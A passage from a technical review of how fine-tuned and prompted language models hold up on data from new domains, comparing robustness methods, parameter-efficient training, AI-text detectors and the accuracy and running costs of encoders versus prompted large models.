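With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.5 has about 165 times the loss of one at p = 0.9, compared with about 7 times under the usual loss.

Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence. It trains the model towards a probability of, say, 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1, and divides the other 0.1 among the wrong labels.

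The ensemble method first trains a weak model that can use only a suspected shortcut, such as the words of the hypothesis in NLI. It then trains the main model while multiplying the two models' probabilities. If the weak model already correctly predicts "contradiction" from the word "not", the combined answer is nearly right, so the main model gains little by learning the same rule. Only the main model is used at test time.

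The table shows how much, in points, each method changed the average score on each task's three new datasets compared with standard fine-tuning. The changes are calculated from the June 2023 scores. A dash means that Yuan and colleagues did not apply the method to that task.

| Method | Sentiment | NLI | NER | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | −0.7 | −3.1 | – | – |
| FreeLB | 0.0 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
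| Focal loss | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Label smoothing | −0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble | −4.1 | −21.9 | – | – |

FreeLB did best, scoring higher than standard fine-tuning on 8 of these 12 new datasets, with an average gain of 0.8 points. This small gain is uncertain. Almost all of the improvement in NLI came from ContractNLI, where FreeLB still scored below a program that always answers "entailment". Yuan and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, FreeLB gained only 0.15 points on new sentiment datasets, well within the variation between runs.

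EDA lowered accuracy on familiar NLI data from 89.4% to 65.6%. A plausible reason is that swapping two words can reverse who did what to whom, and deleting "not" can turn a contradiction into an entailment, yet EDA keeps the old label in both cases. With EDA, the score on ContractNLI rose by 9 points, but only to 46.25%, almost exactly what always answering "entailment" would give. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, random word removal also lowered accuracy on new data, by nearly 2 points.

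The ensemble setup probably failed, so its results are a poor test of the method. The model scored only 50.7% on Amazon reviews, the source of its training data, compared with 90.9% for standard fine-tuning. Its NLI scores on ContractNLI and WANLI are both listed as 17.79, which looks like a copying error.

The table leaves out toxicity because Yuan and colleagues published two different sets of scores for standard fine-tuning. FreeLB's average gain on new toxicity data is either 1.2 or 5.0 points, depending on which set is right. With either set, the gain is by far the largest on AdvCivil, and accuracy on Civil Comments falls, as it would if the model flagged more comments as toxic.

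Yuan and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023 and still concluded that the five methods offer no significant improvement over standard fine-tuning.

None of the five methods gives the model new information about the task. EDA and FreeLB train it to tolerate small changes to an input, but tweets differ from product reviews in much more than a few words. Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples, which may include rare exceptions to a shortcut, but it also gives more weight to mislabelled ones. If two datasets define "neutral" or "toxic" differently, changing the loss cannot teach the model the new dataset's definition.

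### Training fewer weights

If large updates to the pretrained weights cause harm, a developer could leave those weights alone and train something small beside them. There are several common ways to do this:

- **Adapters** are small networks inserted between or within the layers of the frozen model.
- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** adds a trainable correction to a table of weights. A table of 768 × 768 has 589,824 weights. LoRA can write the correction as the product of a 768 × 8 table and an 8 × 768 table, which have 12,288 weights together, about 2% as many.
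- **Prompt tuning** trains a few vectors placed before the input. Prefix-tuning is similar but adds vectors inside the model's layers too.

The original weights stay fixed, but the added parts alter what passes through the network, so the features can still change. These methods limit distortion but do not rule it out.

The BOSS experiments included adapters for most tasks and prompt tuning for question answering. Yuan and colleagues fitted the same trend lines to these models and the fully fine-tuned ones. This suggests that training fewer weights mostly changes how well a model learns the task. It does not seem to give unusually high scores on new data for a given score on familiar data. However, they removed outliers by hand, so the plots can't rule out a modest benefit.

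The evidence is clearer on recognising unfamiliar inputs. In *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) trained six GPT-style models to identify what a customer was asking for, then tested whether the models' scores could separate known types of request from types left out of training. On closely related banking requests, full fine-tuning of GPT-J, the largest model, gave an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.940 to 0.958 for LoRA, adapters and prefix-tuning, and 0.891 for training only the output layer.

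The advantage was less consistent in other settings. When the unfamiliar requests were very different from the training data, the best of the three methods beat full fine-tuning of GPT-J by only 0.002. With another model, GPT-Neo, prefix-tuning did much worse than full fine-tuning on the banking requests. Cho and colleagues measured only whether a model could detect unfamiliar requests, and a model that does this well may still mislabel a film review from a new website.

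Kim and colleagues found that a method that updates only part of the network's existing weights was 91.75% accurate on new text, practically the same as standard fine-tuning at 91.79%.

### Staying close to the pretrained weights

Weight averaging starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then moves the model part of the way back. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model uses

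(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more of the pretrained model. With an encoder such as BERT, a developer would first need to train an output layer on the frozen network, because the pretrained model has none for the task.

A closely related approach pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values during training instead of afterwards. It adds a penalty proportional to |θ − θ₀|² to the loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, so a weight moves far from its pretrained value only if this lowers the training loss enough to outweigh the penalty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with this penalty scored 92.15% on new sentiment data, the highest score apart from ROAST's. The gain of 0.36 points over standard fine-tuning is consistent with the feature-distortion argument, but it is small compared with the gains in image classification.

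Weight averaging has little room to help much more in sentiment analysis on reviews, because RoBERTa-large already loses only about 4.5 points on the new datasets. Testing it on tweets or on names in social media posts would be more informative, because ordinary fine-tuned models lose far more there.

### More training data

Fine-tuning on more examples from the same source improves performance on new data, but usually by less than on familiar data. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B once with only a handful of examples ("5-shot") and once with the full training set. The full sets range from 30,000 reviews for sentiment to more than 390,000 sentence pairs for NLI. The table gives the 5-shot score first, then the score with the full set.

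| Task | Familiar data | Average on three new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 66.7 → 90.6 | 50.3 → 58.7 |
| Toxicity | 66.1 → 86.3 | 51.7 → 64.8 |
| NLI | 33.2 → 90.6 | 31.3 → 51.9 |
| Question answering | 57.7 → 94.4 | 21.6 → 52.9 |

The source drop grew in all four tasks, even though the model improved on new data. In sentiment analysis it nearly doubled, from 16 to 32 points. The source drop alone would therefore make the model that had barely learned the task look more robust. Part of the improvement in NLI comes from ContractNLI, where the model trained on few examples apparently answered "contradiction" nearly every time.

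These results compare two extremes, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by going from 30,000 reviews to 60,000.

### More varied training data

Fine-tuning on more varied data helps when the added examples include something the model needs to handle the new text. In WILDS, training on a mix of product categories slightly improved results on Amazon reviews from unseen categories. But combining three review sources did not help Harkare and colleagues' models on tweets, probably because reviews of any kind contain little of the language used in tweets.

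A small amount of well-chosen data can have a much larger effect than a general robustness method, as it did when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added pairs like those in HANS to MNLI. But the added examples can introduce new shortcuts.

### Detecting AI-written text

In some tasks, the pretrained network already contains most of what transfers to new data. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, studied detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. On text from generators missing from the training data, a fine-tuned detector had an AUC of 0.831. A simple classifier trained on the features of the untouched pretrained model had 0.752. Guessing gives 0.5, so the simple classifier recovered

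(0.752 − 0.5) / (0.831 − 0.5) = 76%

of the detector's above-chance performance.

Language models tend to write more predictable text than people do. Smirnov argues that pretrained features already reflect how predictable a text is, and that fine-tuning a detector mainly strengthens this signal. To test this, Smirnov split the detector's score into a part that follows the pretrained signal and a part that fine-tuning added. On unseen generators, the first part had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86, and the second only 0.55 to 0.60.

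Another test compared human and AI texts that the detector represented as equally predictable. The AUC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58 but stayed at 0.99 on news text from a source in the training data. The detector had evidently learned clues about its training data other than predictability, but these helped little on unseen generators.

Another simple classifier, trained on about 25 examples of each class, reached 0.893 on unseen generators, while the detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts reached 0.831. The two were trained on different data, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning is harmful. When Smirnov trained both kinds of model on the same data, full fine-tuning did better for four of the five network designs.

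Detectors that rely on predictability can mistake careful, formal human writing for AI text, because it is predictable too. One detector flagged 69% of formal human writing from other sources when set to catch 90% of AI text from unseen generators. Smirnov tried several training methods meant to make a detector rely on the same features across generators. None removed these false alarms without weakening detection of unseen generators or shifting the false alarms to another group of writers.

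The contrast with MNLI, where training only the output layer did poorly, probably comes from pretraining. Learning to predict missing words, or to spot replaced ones as ELECTRA does, teaches a network which words are likely, but does much less to teach it how to compare a premise with a hypothesis. A developer can check whether training only the output layer is enough for a given task by training one on the frozen network and comparing it with full fine-tuning on a small labelled sample of the new text.

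## Do prompted large models hold up better than fine-tuned ones?

On new data, a prompted large model usually does better than a small model fine-tuned on some other dataset, but worse than a model fine-tuned on the new data itself. Prompted models' scores also tend to drop less from familiar to new data, though in some tasks this is because they start much lower. The reason for their advantage is harder to establish, because most comparisons set a very large prompted model against a small fine-tuned one, and the large model's pretraining data may have included the test data.

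### What counts as a shift for a prompted model

A prompted model receives an instruction and the text to label. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Calderon and colleagues say such a model faces a domain shift when the examples come from a different domain than the text to label, for instance when the examples are book reviews and the text is an airline review. A model that gets only an instruction has no source domain in this sense, so it can't have a source drop.

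This definition is hard to apply to a prompted large model, because its pretraining data may include book reviews, airline reviews and even the test set. Yuan and colleagues note that the only shift anyone can confirm for such a model is a shift in time, by testing it on data released after its pretraining data was collected.

The domain of the examples in the prompt seems to matter little. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on ten new datasets, once with examples from the familiar dataset and once with examples from the new dataset's training data. The familiar examples gave higher scores on seven of the ten datasets, and the average score across all ten was 1 point higher with them. The new dataset's examples gave higher scores on DynaSent and on both question-answering sets, where they may have shown the model what kind of question to expect.

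### The BOSS comparison

The table compares the small fine-tuned models in BOSS with text-davinci-003, whose prompt included a few examples from the familiar dataset. The scores on new data are averages over each task's three datasets.

| Task | Familiar data, fine-tuned | Familiar data, prompted | New data, fine-tuned | New data, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
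| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| NER | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models are better for familiar data and prompted models for new data. The sentiment analysis results fit this conclusion well. The fine-tuned model led by 6 points on Amazon reviews, but the prompted model led by an average of 16 points on the new datasets, almost entirely because of DynaSent and SemEval. In named entity recognition (NER), however, the fine-tuned model stayed ahead on all three new datasets, by 12 points on news and 2 to 3 points on legal text and social media. The few examples in a prompt can't fully convey a dataset's list of entity types and its rules for where an entity starts and ends.

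The conclusion also depends on which model is prompted. Text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned models on 9 of the 15 new datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo on 7 and LLaMA-7B on only 3.

The choice of test sets also favoured the prompted models. BOSS tends to include datasets on which the fine-tuned model did badly, so almost any model with different weaknesses would compare well on them. A fairer comparison would include rejected datasets such as IMDb and Yelp, on which the fine-tuned sentiment model did well.

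### A small drop and a high score

Calderon and colleagues avoided this selection by using natural shifts in both directions. They compared the best fine-tuned model for each task with GPT-4 prompted with four examples. To limit costs, they used only three domains and 600 test examples per task. The table gives average F1 when the training data or prompt examples came from the test domain, and then when they came from another domain.

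| Task | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 → 91.7 | 95.2 → 94.7 |
| NLI | 91.0 → 89.0 | 87.0 → 86.0 |
| Question answering | 83.7 → 83.5 | 71.0 → 71.1 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 → 47.2 | 51.0 → 47.9 |

GPT-4 had a smaller drop than the fine-tuned model in every task, but it scored clearly higher on new domains only in sentiment analysis. In aspect-based sentiment, the fine-tuned model lost 27 points and GPT-4 lost 3, but their scores on new domains were within a point of each other. In question answering, GPT-4 lost nothing but still scored 12 points lower than the fine-tuned model. In natural language inference (NLI), Llama 2 70B lost only 0.3 points but scored 56.3 on new domains, 33 points below the fine-tuned model.

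Calderon and colleagues think prompted models lose less because four examples tie a model only weakly to the source domain, whereas fine-tuning adjusts its weights to fit that domain. This also limits how much a prompted model can gain from good examples. With examples from the right domain, GPT-4 scored only 51.0 in aspect-based sentiment, compared with 74.4 for a model fine-tuned on that domain. A company could therefore gain about 26 points by training a model on labelled data from its own market, though it might conclude from GPT-4's 3-point drop that such data would hardly help.

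When a prompted model does badly on a new domain, the domain is usually hard. Differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 94% of the variation in prompted models' source drops in sentiment analysis and 99% in aspect-based sentiment analysis, far more than for fine-tuned models. GPT-4's worst source drop in sentiment analysis was 11 points, but its worst target drop was 2 points.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

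GPT-4 and RoBERTa differ in size and pretraining as well as in how developers adapt them to a task. To separate these factors, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods on the same models, seven sizes of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion weights. For in-context learning, they put 16 labelled examples in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on 16 labelled examples for 40 passes, having it answer "Yes" or "No" through its existing output layer instead of a new one. They tested both versions on the word-overlap part of HANS.

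For models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, prompting and fine-tuning differed by at most 3 points. At 6.7 and 13 billion, the fine-tuned models were 8 to 12 points ahead on average, depending on whether the examples came from MNLI or RTE. At 30 billion, the two methods were within 2 points. A second test, on the paraphrase set PAWS, was less informative because most models of both kinds did no better than always giving the same answer.

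The results depended on when training stopped. Only the largest fine-tuned models did well on HANS when the researchers kept the version of each model that scored best on familiar data, as in the figures above. Choosing versions by their HANS scores let some smaller models do well too. This second method uses test data to choose a version, but 50 labelled HANS examples were enough to identify the good versions of one 13-billion-weight model, and a developer could label that many texts from a new source in an afternoon.

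Mosbach and colleagues report that the findings also held for Pythia models and for fine-tuning with LoRA. In a 2025 follow-up, Boglioni and colleagues again saw OPT's scores on new data swing widely during training, but the scores of the newer OLMo 2 did not, so some of the instability may be specific to OPT. They also found that success on one NLI test set doesn't predict success on another, which limits what can be concluded from HANS alone.

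Still, the equal-size comparison is good evidence that changing a model's weights does not in itself make it less robust than prompting would. Much of the prompted models' lead in BOSS probably came from their size and pretraining.

### Newer comparisons

The closest recent match to the BOSS comparison comes from hate speech. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, used three datasets of social media posts and tested all six ways of training on one and moving to another. They compared a BERT classifier trained on the first dataset with LLaMA-3-8B, a 2024 model that answered ten differently worded questions about each post. They also used LLaMA to teach BERT:

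1. LLaMA gave each unlabelled post from the new dataset a probability of being hateful, averaged over the ten questions.
2. The researchers kept the posts for which LLaMA gave either answer a probability of at least 85%.
3. They fine-tuned BERT further on those posts, using LLaMA's answers as labels.

| Model | Human labels from the new dataset | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on the old dataset | 0 | 0.672 |
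| The same BERT, trained further on its own confident answers | 0 | 0.647 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 0 | 0.874 |
| BERT trained further on LLaMA's confident answers | 0 | 0.861 |
| BERT trained further on model and human labels, best version | 2,000 | 0.914 |

Because these scores are AUCs, label shift can't explain the gap between BERT and LLaMA as it might in BOSS. Adding 200 to 800 human-labeled examples to the model-labeled ones, depending on the datasets, was enough to beat the best method without human labels. With human labels alone, BERT usually remained behind even with 2,000 examples. The researchers had removed many posts that annotators called offensive but not hateful. Real moderation has to deal with those posts, so it would probably be harder for all the models.

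The ranking is the same on ContractNLI. A BERT-large trained on contracts scores slightly higher than current prompted models, and the model fine-tuned on MNLI scores far below both.

Fine-tuning a larger model on many datasets is another option. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained Qwen3-4B on 36 English hate-speech datasets, then repeated the training with one test dataset left out at a time. On the left-out datasets, the fine-tuned model averaged 56.4 over 17 tasks, compared with 50.4 for the same model without fine-tuning and 55.3 for a prompted GPT-5 mini. Including the left-out dataset's own training data raised the average to 70.3, a further gain of 13.9 points, which is more than twice the 6-point gain from training on the other datasets alone.

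The broad training also lowered the score on 6 of the 17 tasks. Three of these involve deciding whether abuse is aimed at a target, and the share of targeted posts is 51% in one dataset but 85% to 88% in the other two. Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets were created using different guidelines or collection methods. The prompts didn't include the guidelines, so better prompts might have raised the scores of the models without fine-tuning.

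A fine-tuned large model can also stop following its instructions. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The training partly generalized to new tasks, but the models could fail when asked a completely different question about familiar text. For example, a model trained to judge whether emails are urgent might still judge urgency when asked whether they are polite. Adding general instruction-following data to the training mix reduced the problem.

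Most other recent results favour large prompted models when there are no labels from the new domain. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), fine-tuning helped models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters much less on unfamiliar Italian medical datasets than on familiar ones, and they still did worse than Qwen3-32B prompted with four examples. For grading answers, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends large prompted models over models fine-tuned on another domain.

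But small prompted models can do very badly. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classification without training examples, prompted models with 270 million and 1 billion weights had average F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.36, while the best prompted model, with 12 billion, scored 0.67. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) tested small language models on working out which of several entries a name refers to. Their scores collapsed on new domains when they were only prompted, and they needed training to be usable.

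### What current prompted models still miss

Even in late 2026, prompted models rarely match models trained on labeled target data. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 46 test sets from 23 recent papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had trained on the paper's own labels. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a similar model from OpenAI, showed much the same pattern. Most of these papers trained and tested on data from the same source, so this is mainly a comparison with models trained on the target data, not a test of how fine-tuned models handle data unlike their training data.

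The most common problem was an annotation rule that can't be inferred from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the name's literal meaning and gave the label to 85 posts, while annotators gave it to 150. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports a similar case in classifying violent attacks. Gemini 3 Flash nearly equalled the fine-tuned models on bombings, with an F1 of 0.95, but scored 0.07 on attacks that coders had labelled "Unknown", where the fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65.

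A model fine-tuned on a different dataset has the same difficulty, and may do worse because it has learned that dataset's rules instead. It can learn the right rules from a few hundred labels from the new source. With 500 training labels and a separate validation set, Šuppa and Kopčan closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev and the original methods by fine-tuning encoders, 72% by improving Jev's questions and calibrating its answers, and 97% by fine-tuning the large model Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA.

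### Test data seen in pretraining

Many of the test sets in these comparisons had been public for years before developers trained the large models. If a model's training data included a test set and its labels, the model may reproduce some answers from memory, and its score will overstate how well it handles unfamiliar text. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the prompted models' scores in BOSS.

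Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. MNLI and SQuAD were public too, but text-davinci-003 scored 18 points below the fine-tuned models on MNLI and 11 below on SQuAD, so it clearly hadn't memorised most of the answers. Jev's errors on labels with hidden rules are also evidence against memorisation, because a model that remembered the labels would have got them right without knowing the rules. Neither result rules out a smaller boost from memorisation, which could matter where a prompted model leads by only a few points.

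Checking directly whether a model's pretraining data included the test data is difficult. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detection methods, and most of the results were inconclusive. They found no sign that the models had memorised whole test sets.

Data newer than a model's training data gives a cleaner test. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), which compares models on tables instead of ordinary text, includes eight datasets published after October 2024 for this reason. Such a test is no longer clean once developers train models on later data. For text, researchers could label recent articles by the original CoNLL rules, as Liu and Ritter did, and then compare prompted and fine-tuned models on them.

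### Cost

In February 2026, Valdes Gonzalez compared the accuracy and running costs of fine-tuned encoders and prompted models on four English datasets. The table shows the best encoder for each dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted without examples. Costs are for a million requests at January 2026 prices.

| Dataset | Encoder F1 | Encoder cost | Claude F1 | Claude cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 94.8 | $33 | 96.5 | $1,175 |
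| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 94.4 | $8 | 91.8 | $327 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.6 | $10 | 91.4 | $441 |
| DBPedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 99.4 | $11 | 98.8 | $752 |

The study trained and tested each encoder on parts of the same dataset, the setting in which fine-tuned models do best. It did not test any distribution shift, so developers can't tell from its accuracy figures which model to choose for text from a new source.

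The costs should carry over better, because they depend mainly on the length of the text. An average IMDb request to Claude used 367 input tokens at $3 per million and 5 output tokens at $15 per million, or about $1,175 per million requests. RoBERTa took 0.62 seconds per review on a rented server costing $53 per million seconds, so a million reviews cost about $33. Encoders were usually faster too, but on IMDb's long reviews GPT-4o's median response time was 0.34 seconds, shorter than RoBERTa's.

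These figures leave out the cost of training and labelling. Suppose a company pays $0.50 each for 2,000 labels from its new source. At the prices for IMDb, an encoder saves about $1,142 per million reviews compared with prompting, so the company would recover the $1,000 spent on labels after roughly 900,000 reviews. For a few thousand reviews, prompting would be far cheaper.

The gap in running costs has also narrowed. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, Jev's median cost was $50 per million items, which is a few times the cost of the encoders above rather than dozens of times. This comparison is rough because the texts differ in length.

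A company can also pay for the large model only once, to label training data for a smaller one. In the hate-speech experiments by Shubeli and colleagues, LLaMA labeled at most 5,000 posts, answering ten questions about each. BERT could then classify all later posts at an encoder's running cost, with an average AUC only 0.013 below LLaMA's.
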